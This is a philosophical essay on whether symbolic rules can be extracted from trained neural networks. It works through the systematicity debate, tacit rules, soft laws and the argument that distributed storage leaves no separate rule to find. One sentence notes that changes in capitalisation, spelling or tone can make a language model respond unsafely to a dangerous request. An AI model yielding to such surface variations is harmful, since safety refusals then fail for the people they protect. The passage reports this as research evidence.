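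Fodor and Pylyshyn object that activating features in a network shows which features are present but not how they fit together. Suppose a network represents "John loves Mary" with three features: John as subject, loves, and Mary as object. It would need six for "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally". But "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" has the same six features, so the network can't tell the two apart. More specific features, such as one for being the person who hates Sally, would remove the confusion, but the network would then need roughly as many features as a language has sentences. Another solution is to give the features a grammar, which Fodor and Pylyshyn regard as giving up and adopting symbols.

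*Systematicity redux* states the resulting dilemma. If connectionism can't explain why thought is systematic, it isn't an adequate theory of the mind's architecture. If it explains this by implementing a symbolic system, it isn't an alternative to the symbolic theory.

Both outcomes are bad for connectionism as a theory of the mind, but neither makes rule extraction futile. If a network implements a symbolic system, some symbolic program describes it exactly, and extraction means recovering that program. This might be very hard, like reconstructing source code from compiled software, but a correct answer would exist. The absence argument would fail for such a network, because the network's own operations would carry out the rules.

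A network that is not systematic can still obey rules. The three-input unit has no grammar, yet it computes 2-of-3. A network that handled "dogs chase cats" but not "cats chase dogs" might need a separate rule for each sentence. Extraction would still be possible, but it would produce a long list instead of a compact grammar. Besides, the demand for systematicity applies only to theories of thought, and the engineers who extracted rules from a promoter network never offered that network as a theory of thought.

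Smolensky rejects both options. He says the argument works only against networks in which each concept has its own unit. In a distributed network, a state is a pattern that has parts. He illustrates this with a procedure that Pylyshyn had suggested in a debate, which subtracts the pattern for "cup without coffee" from the pattern for "cup with coffee". The remainder includes features like hot liquid, burnt odour and brown liquid touching porcelain, so it represents coffee in a cup specifically. Starting from "can with coffee" would give a different remainder, without the porcelain.

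These coffee patterns are similar enough to have similar effects on the rest of the network. They therefore function roughly like one repeated symbol in a symbolic system. But they are not identical, so a symbolic description of the network is only approximately right, and the network does not implement it.

The philosophers Louise Antony and Joseph Levine objected in another of the commentaries that this position is unstable. They argued that if the parts of a pattern help explain the network's behaviour, the network is just implementing symbols, and if they don't, any resemblance to a symbolic system is an accident. Smolensky replied that they had left out the case he was describing, in which the parts have real effects that are close to those of symbols but not the same. His reply is logically sound, since two patterns can share most of their features and effects without being identical,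 but it doesn't show that any particular network is like this.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, instead rejected the dilemma's starting point, Fodor and Pylyshyn's assumption that connectionists do without structured representations. Connectionists had made numerous attempts to build such representations into networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, reported that symbolic structures closely approximate the internal representations of several large language models.

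Smolensky's reply to commentators describes a range of views about how network and symbolic models relate. Three of them have quite different consequences for rule extraction:

| View | How symbolic rules relate to the network | What extraction could find |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminativist | No systematic relation | Rules that fit by coincidence, if at all |
| Smolensky's | Approximately true in certain circumstances, for reasons that lie in the network's equations | Approximate rules and the limits within which they hold |
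| Implementationalist | Exactly true | The program that the network carries out |

Only the eliminativist view supports the claim that extraction is futile. To support that claim with Smolensky's account of how networks and symbolic systems differ, someone therefore also needs to argue that approximate rules are worthless.

### Are approximate rules good enough?

Approximate laws explain things in every science. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. No real gas is like that, but the law predicts the pressure of ordinary air well. It also shows that heating a sealed container raises the pressure in proportion to the absolute temperature, which would be hard to see from a list of every molecule's position and speed. Van Gulick similarly argued, against Smolensky's emphasis on exactness, that what matters is the level at which researchers will find generalisations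 that help them understand cognition, and that these needn't be complete or exact.

In 2022 the philosopher Will Fleisher applied this reasoning to AI. He argued that a simpler model can help people understand a trained system even if it works in a completely different way, because scientists' idealised models also misrepresent their targets and still provide understanding. He was answering the common objection that such a model can only rationalise the system's decisions. His argument supports using extracted rules, but it doesn't justify every inaccuracy. The ideal gas law is useful partly because physicists know that it fails at high pressures and near the point where a gas turns to liquid. A set of rules that matches a network on 95% of cases is much less useful if nobody knows what the other 5% have in common.

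(8c) is also weaker than it first appears. Smolensky sometimes makes the strong claim that exact and complete formal laws generally hold only for single units, not for concepts. When two commentators questioned this, he answered that the issue is whether exact conceptual accounts are tractable enough for scientists to use in models, predictions and explanations, not whether they exist in principle.

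The strong claim is false for many artificial networks. If the inputs are yes/no facts that people have concepts for, such as whether a patient has a fever, then Craven's exact list of if-then rules is itself a conceptual description. Some whole networks can even be rewritten as exactly equivalent decision trees. The weaker claim can still be true of these networks, because there may be far too many rules to use. So (8c) gives some support to the argument from cost, but none to the claim that no exact rules exist. It also doesn't rule out a short exact description of a particular network.

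The human mind also differs from most networks that people extract rules from. Smolensky restricted (8c) to intuition and expected that a conceptual description of conscious rule-following would be reasonably precise. He didn't claim that every network trained on a table of medical data would resemble human intuition. Researchers would have to check whether a particular network does.

### Stich's comparison with caloric

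In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, Stich drew a much harsher conclusion from the same hypotheses. He took (8c) to mean that the real, exceptionless laws of cognition exist only at the subconceptual level. If so, he argued, symbolic theories are false and mental symbols probably don't exist.

He compared symbols to caloric. In the late eighteenth century, Antoine Lavoisier and other scientists explained heat as an elastic fluid, caloric, that flows from hot bodies to cold ones. The theory was sophisticated and made increasingly accurate predictions. Eventually the kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of molecules, predicted and explained more. Nothing in the kinetic theory resembled an elastic fluid, so scientists concluded that caloric did not exist.

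Stich admitted that a better theory doesn't always have this effect. Ptolemy was badly wrong about how the planets move, but Copernicus and Galileo gave a better account of the same planets rather than showing that there were none. So Stich had to argue that symbols are more like caloric than like planets. He said that there is no accepted test for this, and that the answer is a judgement call that depends on how different the old and new entities seem.

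His main reason was that beliefs change differently in the two kinds of system. In a symbolic model, someone who stops believing that the hippie touched the debutante adds a "not" to a particular stored structure. Retraining a network adjusts weights throughout it, and generally no stable group of units represents the proposition both before and after. Likewise, a symbolic model learns about echidnas by adding a new symbol for them, while a network typically has no identifiable part that comes to refer to echidnas.

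Smolensky replied that Stich had picked an odd example. Scientists gave up the caloric fluid, but they still use thermodynamics, the large-scale theory of heat, which the kinetic theory explained and made more precise. The history Stich tells supports this reply. Sadi Carnot thought in terms of caloric when he worked out his theory of heat engines, but his conclusion that an engine's maximum efficiency depends only on the temperatures between which it works is still part of physics.

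For rule extraction, whether the laws still hold matters more than whether the fluid exists. If Stich is right that a trained network contains no symbols, extracted rules would be wrong as a description of its parts, but they could still predict its behaviour and explain it at a higher level. His conclusion would be a serious problem for anyone who hopes to find separate symbols inside the network. But it depends on an assumption he made for the sake of argument, that networks like Smolensky's would turn out to predict a broad range of psychological phenomena better than symbolic models.

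### Why would rules match a network even approximately?

Another objection comes from the philosophy of science. Physicists can derive classical laws from quantum mechanics in the appropriate limit. According to this objection, Smolensky is right that symbolic and network models would need the same kind of relation, but there is no reason to expect it. A network's equations describe numbers spreading through thousands of connections, while programmers wrote symbolic models separately to capture how thoughts relate in meaning. The two would be extremely unlikely to match even roughly unless someone had designed the network to implement the symbolic program.

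Smolensky's best example is open to this objection. The circuit network behaves like a rule-based program, but its designers gave it the legal combinations of current, voltage and resistance. The promoter network in Towell and Shavlik's work also started as a set of rules.

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* observes that modern networks learn from data that symbolic systems generated, including human language, computer code and mathematics. Training rewards a network for imitating those systems, so it would be unsurprising if the network came to approximate them, even though nobody designed it to. The objection is weaker still against extraction, because an extraction method looks for whatever rules fit the network, rather than starting with a finished symbolic theory that the network has to match. There might be no good rules to find, but that would be a discovery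 about that particular network.

The same paper places the two kinds of description at different levels of explanation, using three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed. The computational level concerns what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps the system uses to approximate that solution, and the implementation level concerns how the system physically realises them. On this view, symbolic systems belong at the computational level, and networks give an increasingly complete account of the algorithmic level.

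In 1988 Smolensky had doubts about using Marr's levels in this way. He thought they suited machines like adding machines, and that the framework would need to be expanded to allow an algorithm that only approximates the computation at the level above. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* makes roughly that change, suggesting that mechanisms like artificial networks may approximate a symbolic system extremely well without reproducing it perfectly.

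Its evidence also bears on Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2, an early language model, generated had a syntactic structure that appeared nowhere in its training data, and language models generally follow the rules of syntax when they produce new sentences. But changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone could make a model respond unsafely to a dangerous request, which wouldn't happen in a system with strict rules. People aren't perfectly systematic either. Knowledge about the world interferes with how both people and language models judge whether an argument is logically valid. The paper concludes that networks probably fall between implementing symbolic systems and having nothing in common with them.

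This division of labour only partly defends rule extraction. If a network has learned English, a linguist can describe the problem it solves by writing a grammar of English, without looking at the network. That grammar explains much of the network's behaviour, so extraction has to add what the grammar leaves out, including where the network departs from it. For example, raising the threshold from 4 to 5 made the three-input unit stop responding to B and C without A. Someone who knew only that the unit was supposed to compute 2-of-3 would not know this.

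## Conforming to a rule, having it tacitly, and having it written down

The argument from absence depends on what it takes for a rule to be in a system. A system conforms to a rule if its behaviour matches the rule, whatever the inner cause. It has the rule explicitly if it stores the rule in symbols and reads them when it works out an answer. Some philosophers add an intermediate case: a system has a rule tacitly if it stores no statement of the rule, but a single inner cause produces all the behaviour the rule covers.

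Conforming to a rule is easy. *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* mentions the joke of praising someone's mastery of the laws of gravity when he falls over. The falling man conforms to those laws exactly without knowing or using them.

### A calculator, a lookup table and a network

Suppose one calculator adds two single digits by running a stored program. Its processor fetches and executes instructions for adding and for carrying when a column reaches ten, so it has the rule for addition explicitly. A second calculator has no stored program, but it has the rule tacitly because every sum passes through a circuit that engineers wired to add. If the carrying part of that circuit fails, every sum of ten or more comes out wrong.

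A lookup table lists the answers to all 100 sums, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9. It conforms to addition perfectly, but its entries are independent of one another. Someone could change the entry for 3 + 4 to 8, and 4 + 3 would still give 7. The table contains a hundred rules of a sort, such as "for 3 and 4, answer 7", but addition isn't one of them.

A network can work in either way. A single unit that outputs its weighted sum directly, with no threshold, adds two numbers if both its weights are 1. Changing one weight to 2 makes every sum wrong unless the input it multiplies is zero. Another network might be a lookup table with 100 hidden units, each of which fires for one pair of digits. Each hidden unit's connection to the output has the right answer as its weight, so the unit for 3 and 4 contributes 7. Deleting that unit spoils only the answer for that pair.

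| System | Conforms to addition | One cause behind every sum | Stores the rule in symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator with a stored program | yes | yes | yes |
| Calculator with a wired circuit | yes | yes | no |
| Lookup table | yes | no | no |
| Network with one summing unit | yes | yes | no |
| Network with 100 hidden units | yes | no | no |

Symbolic systems, like networks, can lack explicit rules. Aizawa (1994), in *Representations without Rules, Connectionism and the Syntactic Argument*, notes that a Turing machine can have only numbers on its tape, because its instructions are part of the machine. It works by rules without representing them. So finding no written rules in a network doesn't by itself show that the network works differently from a symbolic system.

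One distinctive advantage of explicit rules is that a system can adopt a new one quickly. People can follow an unfamiliar rule almost as soon as they hear it. Hadley (1990), in *Connectionism, Rule Following, and Symbolic Manipulation*, took this as evidence that people have a general mechanism for interpreting rules, whereas the networks of the time needed long training to embody each one. Current language models can often follow a new rule that a user types into the prompt. The rule is then explicit in the model's input, but rule extraction is about what training has put into the weights, where the rule could be present only tacitly or not at all.

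### Why behaviour alone can't identify the rule

In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished between behaviour that fits a rule and behaviour that a rule guides. Behaviour fits a rule if the rule describes it correctly. Quine thought a rule guides someone only if they know the rule and can state it. He was criticising the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that speakers tacitly know grammatical rules they can't state. Two grammars might allow exactly the same sentences, and a speaker's behaviour would then fit both. Quine asked what could make one of them the speaker's actual grammar.

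Saul Kripke raised a more radical doubt in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. He considered someone who has never added a number as large as 57, and defined a function called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both addition and quus. She answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57, but if she had meant quus by "+" all along, the right answer would be 5. Kripke's sceptic argues that no fact about her past behaviour or her mind settles which she meant. Her dispositions don't settle it either, because they cover only a limited range of numbers and include a tendency to make mistakes. The same doubt applies to machines. A calculator that fails on very large numbers could be adding badly or computing something else correctly, and which it is doing depends on what its designers intended.

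Much of Kripke's problem doesn't affect rule extraction, which aims to describe what a network does, not what it ought to do. If a network gives 5 for every sum involving a number of 57 or more, faithful rules should include that behavior. In practice, though, a researcher who has tried only small numbers won't know about it.

The philosopher Céline Budding gives an example with two rules. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, imagines a network that correctly tells cats from dogs. It might conform to the rule "pointy ears mean cat, floppy ears mean dog" or to the rule "slitted pupils mean cat, round pupils mean dog". Suppose that all the cats in the training pictures have pointy ears and slitted pupils, and all the dogs have floppy ears and round pupils:

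| Animal | Rule about ears | Rule about pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Pointy ears, slitted pupils (in training) | cat | cat |
| Floppy ears, round pupils (in training) | dog | dog |
| Floppy ears, slitted pupils (new) | dog | cat |
| Pointy ears, round pupils (new) | cat | dog |

A single threshold unit with one input for pointy ears and one for slitted pupils can follow different rules and still classify every training picture correctly. If it outputs "cat" when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches 2, any two weights that add up to at least 2 will do this. With a weight of 3 for ears and 1 for pupils, the unit follows the rule about ears, and swapping the weights makes it follow the rule about pupils. With weights of 1 and 1, it outputs "cat" only if the animal has both features.

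Budding describes a real image classifier that did well at recognising horses. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found that it was relying on a watermark in the horse pictures. Its developers hadn't noticed, because the test pictures came from the same collection and had the watermark too.

The cat-and-dog network's response to a picture of a floppy-eared animal with slitted pupils would show which rule the network conforms to. But testing more sums could not distinguish the summing unit from the network with 100 hidden units, because both give the same output in every possible case. Pedagogical extraction methods, which use only inputs and outputs, can therefore tell the rule about ears from the rule about pupils, but they can't show whether a network adds or has memorised a table. That difference matters only for the more ambitious aim of recovering the network's reasoning.

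### Davies's definition of a tacit rule

The philosopher Gareth Evans answered Quine in 1981. He described a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to make 100 sentences. One theory of this language has 100 entries, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another has 21 entries, one for each name and predicate and one for the rule that combines them. Both theories assign the same meanings to all 100 sentences, but a speaker's mind could match one and not the other. If the speaker has a single inner state for each name, losing one of those states affects all ten sentences that contain the name, whereas a speaker who learned the sentences one by one can lose one without losing the others. So there can be a fact about which rules lie behind someone's behaviour even if the person can't state them.

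Martin Davies developed this idea into a general account, which he applied to networks in 1990. On his account, a tacit rule has to meet three conditions.

- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs represent something. Otherwise nobody could say which of its responses belong together in meaning.
- Causal systematicity: responses that share a pattern in meaning also share a cause. Davies asks whether the system has "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor".
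- Syntactic structure: the inputs that belong together have some physical property in common, and this property brings the shared cause into play. "Syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar here.

Budding illustrates the conditions with a network that completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin". Sentences about the Eiffel Tower might begin "The Eiffel Tower is located in" or "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". In a causally systematic network, all of these activate the same inner part, which leads to "Paris". If a researcher changes that part so that it leads to "Berlin", every sentence about the tower gets the new answer. In a network that has memorised its examples, each sentence has its own route to the answer, so changing one route affects only one sentence. An experiment can therefore distinguish the two networks even if their outputs are identical beforehand.

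Causal systematicity is always relative to a pattern. A network might have one inner cause for all sentences about the Eiffel Tower, another for the Brandenburg Gate, and so on for thousands of sights. It would be systematic about each sight, but the way it handles the locations of sights in general might still resemble a lookup table. A researcher who asks whether a network has tacit rules therefore needs to specify which rules.

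### Why Davies thought networks meet the conditions only approximately

Davies argued that networks with distributed representations lack the required syntactic structure. He relied on Smolensky's coffee example, in which the pattern for coffee changes with the context. No single pattern is present whenever the input concerns coffee, so there is no guarantee that all such inputs activate the same inner cause. Davies concluded that it is only approximately true that such a network has tacit rules. He also thought this was a problem for connectionism, because thought might turn out to be strictly systematic.

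The inference from "no shared property" to "no shared cause" can fail. Suppose coffee in a cup activates features A and B, coffee in a can activates A and C, and coffee spilled on a table activates B and C. No feature is active in all three cases, but a unit that fires when at least two of the three features are active would fire in every case, and everything that depends on that unit would have a common cause. Davies could reply that the unit must also not fire for things other than coffee. In a distributed network, cocoa in a cup might activate A and B too. Whether a network has a common cause specific to coffee therefore depends on how its activation patterns overlap, which researchers have to find out case by case.

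In 1998 the philosopher Jürgen Schröder objected that Davies's criterion puts distributed networks in the same class as lookup tables. Neither has a strict common cause for the responses that a rule covers, so on Davies's account both merely conform to the rule. This is an odd result because the two behave differently. A table has no answer for an input that isn't listed, but a distributed network can often handle a new input because that input activates many of the same units as familiar ones. Deleting a unit from a distributed network may also slightly affect many answers, whereas deleting a table entry affects only one.

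Schröder proposed a modified version of causal systematicity to distinguish the two. He linked it to the idea that a single structure can give a thing several dispositions. For example, the free electrons in copper explain why it conducts both electricity and heat. Similarly, one set of weights could explain many of a network's responses without containing a separate part for each rule. Schröder added that a rule might be psychologically real even if it doesn't cause anything by itself.

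If he is right, an extraction method that looks for a separate part of the network for each rule could fail even when the network's responses have a common explanation. Treating shared causes as a matter of degree is more useful for extraction, because two responses might share 95% of the connections they depend on or only 5%, and a yes-or-no criterion hides that difference.

### Budding's case for language models

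Budding argues that large language models can have tacit rules in a slightly weaker sense than Davies's. She considers his conditions one at a time.

A language model's inputs and outputs are easy to describe semantically because they are sequences of words, which conventionally refer to things. Like Davies, Budding doesn't require the states between them to mean anything to a human observer.

For syntactic structure, Budding relaxes Davies's condition that inputs with related meanings share an identical property. She thinks it is enough if the network gives them similar representations, provided that the similarity leads it to process them through the same mechanism. Her evidence is the embedding layer, the first stage of a language model, which turns each word into a long list of numbers and gives words with similar meanings similar lists. As she sees it, this layer sorts inputs by meaning,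 which is what the identical property was supposed to do in Davies's account.

Her appeal to the embedding layer is stronger than she suggests in one respect. In a standard transformer, this layer gives a word the same list of numbers wherever the word occurs, apart from any numbers added to mark its position. "Coffee" therefore starts out with an identical property in every sentence, as Davies required, and context only has an effect in later layers. But her appeal is also weaker than she suggests, because the embedding layer processes words (or pieces of words) one at a time and so can't detect that two differently worded sentences state the same fact. Later layers have to do that, so the case for a common cause depends on them.

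For causal systematicity, Budding relies on experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues. When they edited a fact stored in a language model, its answers to paraphrases usually changed too, while most unrelated answers didn't, as one would expect if the answers to the paraphrases shared a cause. She calls this evidence "compelling" but preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to carry over to paraphrases or changed unrelated answers, perhaps because the same units contribute to many different responses. Other researchers found that edits in different places worked about as well, so Meng and colleagues' method of locating a fact may not reliably find the common cause, which might be spread over several layers. The experiments also used an early model, GPT-J, and Budding only thinks it reasonable to assume that later models are similar.

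Davies and Budding disagree less about networks than about how strict the definition of a tacit rule should be. Davies said that descriptions of networks as having tacit rules are approximately true, and Budding lowers the standard so that an approximate match counts. *Rules and Representations in the Classicism-Connectionism Debate*, which denies that networks can implement tacit rules, uses its own definition. Rule extraction can proceed without settling what "tacit" means, as long as Budding is right that at least some rules have an inner cause that researchers can find and change. That would be enough to refute the claim that a system without explicit rules contains no structure that carries a rule. The rules in her example are very specific, though. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" covers many sentences, but it is a single fact, and the experiments don't show that a model has an equally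 unified cause for a general rule of inference.

Usually a rule is tacit because finding it takes a lot of interpretation, and better tools could reveal it. Budding also considers the possibility that a network contains a structure that guides its behaviour as a rule would, but that nobody could put into words even in principle. Extraction would then fail. Budding adds that what people can describe depends on the concepts they have, so a structure they can't describe in everyday language might be describable in technical terms.

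### Representations without rules

Terry Horgan and John Tienson defended a more radical view, which they called "representations without rules". They agreed with Fodor and Pylyshyn that thoughts have parts and a grammar, but denied that any tractable set of precise rules over these thoughts describes how one leads to the next. If they are right, a network could contain symbols and still have no such rules to extract.

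Their claim concerns rules at the level of representations, and doesn't imply that thinking is random or that the underlying units disobey their equations. To explain what they meant by soft laws, Aizawa uses the rule "if someone wants a beer and believes there is one in the fridge, she goes to the fridge". Some exceptions to this rule have nothing to do with psychology, such as when she has a stroke on the way, and every theory of the mind can accept those. Other exceptions are psychological. She may not want to miss the conversation, she may be on a diet, or she may think there is a bomb in the fridge.

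Traditional cognitive scientists expect that all the psychological exceptions can eventually be written into the rule. The resulting law, which Horgan and Tienson called "quasi-exceptionless", would fail only when something goes wrong at a lower level. They thought that the list of psychological exceptions has no end, and that the laws of thought are therefore soft, meaning that they can fail even when the thinker's body and brain are working normally.

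Horgan and Tienson's main reason came from examples of skilled decisions. A basketball player deciding whether to pass or shoot may take into account her own speed, how well she and each of her teammates are shooting, the positions of five opponents and their weaknesses, the time remaining, where the referees are standing and the tempo of the game. Horgan and Tienson thought most human decisions are like this, and that nobody could list all the relevant factors even in principle. As Aizawa notes, traditional cognitive scientists can look at the same examples and expect the opposite. The fact that nobody has finished a long list isn't evidence that it can't be finished. *Rules and Representations in the Classicism-Connectionism Debate* also finds Horgan and Tienson's argument that everyday psychological laws have a kind of exception that physical laws lack unpersuasive.

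Networks mattered to Horgan and Tienson because they seemed to offer a way for such a mind to exist. In 1988 they admitted that no existing network fitted their view, since none had structured representations, and in 1992 they still called it an open question whether one could. In their example of how soft laws might arise, a network is trained to go into state C on input A and state D on input B, but it can't be in both states at once. The two generalisations don't determine what it will do if it gets A and B together.

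Suppose a unit outputs C when the sum of its weighted inputs is positive and D when it is negative. With a weight of 3 for A and −2 for B, the unit outputs C for A alone, D for B alone, and C for both together. With weights of 2 and −3, it gives the same outputs for A and B alone but D for both together. The rules "if A, then C" and "if B, then D" hold for either set of weights, other things being equal, so they don't predict this difference.

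### Aizawa's criticism

Aizawa defends the "syntactic argument", an objection that Horgan and Tienson had anticipated. According to this argument, precise equations determine how each pattern of activity in a network leads to the next. If the patterns have meanings, there must also be a precise account of which pattern has which meaning. Together, the equations and this account yield precise rules that connect meanings with meanings, so the laws can't be soft.

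He demonstrates it on a network with two input units and two output units. When both inputs are off, both outputs stay off. In all other cases, both outputs come on, which means "start fleeing". The rules depend on what the input patterns mean:

| Input units | What the network does | Detailed reading | Coarse reading | Uneven reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | stays | no dog | no dog | no dog |
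| 0, 1 | flees | dog on the right | dog | no dog |
| 1, 0 | flees | dog on the left | dog | dog |
| 1, 1 | flees | dogs on both sides | dog | dog |

The detailed reading produces four rules, one for each pattern. The coarse reading produces two, "if there is no dog, don't flee" and "if there is a dog, flee". On the uneven reading, "no dog" covers one pattern that leads to fleeing and one that doesn't, so Aizawa writes the rule as "if there is no dog, flee or don't flee". He counts this as quasi-exceptionless because one of the two always happens.

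That defends precise rules only in a trivial sense, since a rule that permits every outcome predicts nothing. Still, when the same condition seems to lead to different results during extraction, a finer reading of the network's states may restore a definite rule, as the detailed reading does here.

Aizawa's answer to the example of A and B together is more convincing. The weights of any particular network determine what it will do, and Horgan and Tienson's two generalisations leave this open only because they omit the weights. Extraction always starts from a particular trained network, so a researcher can present A and B together and add the result to the rules.

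Aizawa says that the rules in his syntactic argument run from each representation to the next. If a chess player first notices a threat and then considers ways to meet it, the rules have to include those steps. This is his reply to the objection that the argument treats every mind as an enormous table, such as a list that matches every possible chess position with a move. Hidden units count as steps if their activity has a meaning, and otherwise the rules skip them. An extraction method that relates only inputs to outputs can therefore miss rules that a method that interprets the hidden units would find.

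Horgan and Tienson's remaining defence is that the rules have to be tractable, and they said that a mere list of every input with its output wouldn't qualify. Aizawa replies that even if such lists are intractable, the network still has precise laws and not soft ones, so the theory loses its most distinctive part. He also argues that Horgan and Tienson have no definition of "tractable" that excludes lists. A finite list is a legitimate computer program. The usual mathematical test is how fast the amount of work grows as the input gets longer, and it doesn't apply to a network with a fixed number of inputs.

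Aizawa's second reply doesn't help anyone who wants to read the rules. He quotes John Heil's complaint that a finite task could still take longer than the history of the universe. He answers that the network already fits inside a brain and finishes in time, and that describing it by rules adds nothing to the network. That is true of the network, but a person who extracts the rules has to write them out.

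His claim that these rules "govern" the network is also too strong if it means more than conformity. If only the inputs and outputs have meanings, his method gives the same list of 100 sums for the summing unit and for the network with 100 hidden units. The method doesn't test whether the sums have a common cause, so it can't show that a network has a rule tacitly in Davies's sense. *A defence of connectionism against the "syntactic" argument* (2001) disputes his way of assigning rules for a different reason, based on how researchers build and use cognitive models.

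Horgan and Tienson later connected their view with dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how states change over time. According to *Intertheory Relations in Cognitive Science* (Ezquerro and Martínez Manrique, 2004), Horgan and Tienson extended Marr's three levels to allow for mathematics other than algorithms. This change doesn't by itself exclude rules. *Dynamics in Cognitive Science* points out that one can divide the states of a continuous system into discrete ones, which may then follow the kind of rules that automata theory studies.

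If Horgan and Tienson are right about a particular network, extraction could recover its representations and some rules of thumb for how they interact. Adding conditions would make the rules more accurate, but no readable set of rules would cover every exception. If Aizawa is right, an exact set of rules exists for every network whose states have meanings, but it may be no better than a table. Neither view makes extraction futile, because rules of thumb can be informative and an exact set may be short.

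A network might also follow precise rules in only part of what it does. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) contrasts two accounts of how a symbolic theory can apply to a network. On the standard account, the theory describes an idealised portion of the network's behaviour, but the network has the theory neither explicitly nor tacitly. On the alternative, which the paper calls "rogue", there are two systems, or two aspects of one system, and one of them does embody the theory. In a rogue network, a researcher could extract exact rules from one part but would need a different kind of description for the rest.

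## Whether distributed storage leaves any separate rule to find

If a network's reasoning follows a particular rule, something in the network should produce the answers the rule covers without producing all the others. That may be impossible if every weight contributes to every answer. This is the best form of the absence argument, and it comes from *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990), which is about beliefs rather than rule extraction.

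### Networks A and B

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. According to Ramsey and colleagues, it treats beliefs as "functionally discrete", meaning that a person can gain or lose one while the rest stay the same. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

In folk psychology, a belief can also cause one action and play no part in another. In their example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief is enough to convince him that the butler is lying, and people ordinarily assume there is a fact about whether the first belief, the second or both convinced him.

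Many symbolic models of memory share these assumptions. In a semantic network, each remembered proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts involved. A programmer can delete "cats have paws" without changing anything else.

Ramsey and colleagues contrasted this with a small neural network, Network A, which judges whether sentences about animals are true. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight input units encode the animal and eight encode the feature, so "Dogs have fur" becomes 11000011 00001111. Ten of the 16 training sentences are true, such as "Fish have gills", and six are false, such as "Fish have fleas". Backpropagation adjusted the weights until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. Everything the network has learned is stored in 68 weights and five biases (a bias acts as a threshold).

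Their first claim is that it makes no sense to ask which stored proposition caused an answer. Many weights and hidden units contribute to the network's output for any sentence, and each also contributes to its output for many others. No part of the network represents "Dogs have fur" in particular, so no part could be active only when that proposition matters.

They trained Network B the same way, but added "Fish have eggs" as a seventeenth sentence. The two networks' weights differ in many places, and no identifiable part of the difference represents the belief that fish have eggs.

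Both networks have learned that dogs have fur, and so would countless others trained on slightly longer or shorter lists. The second claim is that these networks share no feature that a theory of units and weights could name and use in a generalisation. Ramsey and colleagues call them a "chaotically disjunctive set", whereas folk psychology treats the people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural group.

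The comparison between A and B is weaker than it looks. As Shea (2003) notes in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, networks trained on identical examples usually end up with quite different weights if they start from different random weights. A and B might have differed just as much if they had learned the same 16 sentences. A better test would be to take the trained Network A and look for the smallest change that adds the sentence about eggs. Researchers have since run experiments much like this on language models.

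### What the argument needs to reach rules

Ramsey and colleagues argued only that if human memory works like Network A, then beliefs as folk psychology conceives them do not exist. To turn this into an argument against rule extraction, one has to add two premises. The first is that a rule in a network would have to be a separate item, active on some occasions and idle on others. The second is that extraction fails unless it finds such an item. Craven's definition of extraction rules out the second premise because it requires only a close match to the network's predictions.

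A good description of Network A's behaviour is easy to find, even if no part of the network stores "Dogs have fur". All 16 of its trained answers follow from a short rule: dogs and cats have fur, paws, fleas and legs, fish have scales, fins and gills, and every other combination is false. Three animals and seven features make 21 sentences, so training left out five. Ramsey and colleagues report the network's response to two of these. It accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", as the rule predicts. Anyone could check the other three, which are "Dogs have gills", "Fish have fur" and "Fish have paws".

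The argument does cast doubt on the more ambitious aim of recovering the network's reasoning. Network A might have accepted "Cats have legs" because cats have whatever dogs have, or because whatever has paws has legs. On Ramsey and colleagues' view, there may be no fact about which of these rules it used.

This demand differs from the one Davies made of tacit rules. He required a single cause behind all the cases a rule covers. A thoroughly mixed network meets that requirement too easily, since all its answers depend on the same weights, but it may lack a cause specific to any one rule.

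### Objections and rejoinders

Some critics objected that Network A is a toy that could never scale up to human memory, and that people can learn a fact from hearing it once, without massive retraining. Ramsey and colleagues answered that they didn't need to defend the model, because their claim was conditional and they would "win by default" if memory turned out not to work like Network A. Someone who argues that rule extraction is futile can't use this defence, because that argument works only if real trained networks are like Network A.

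Another objection was that the separate items might exist but be hard to see. A computer can scatter a document's sentences across its memory so that casual inspection wouldn't reveal them, but someone who understood the system could still erase one sentence without changing the others. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a network might have a similar hidden code, and that finding one would leave their argument "seriously undermined". They thought their critics had to show that such a code was likely.

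Critics suggested looking for individual beliefs in the activity of the hidden units. The sentence "Dogs have fur" produces the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 on the four hidden units of Network A, and each sentence has its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that these patterns don't last long enough to be beliefs. A person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it, but a network has a pattern only while it is processing the relevant input, and it can have only one at a time.

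The critics' next candidate was the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) similarly locates standing beliefs in a network's weights and active judgements in its activations. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that dispositions last, but denied that they are separate. They saw no way for one disposition to contribute to an answer while another stayed idle, because the same weights underlie all of Network A's dispositions.

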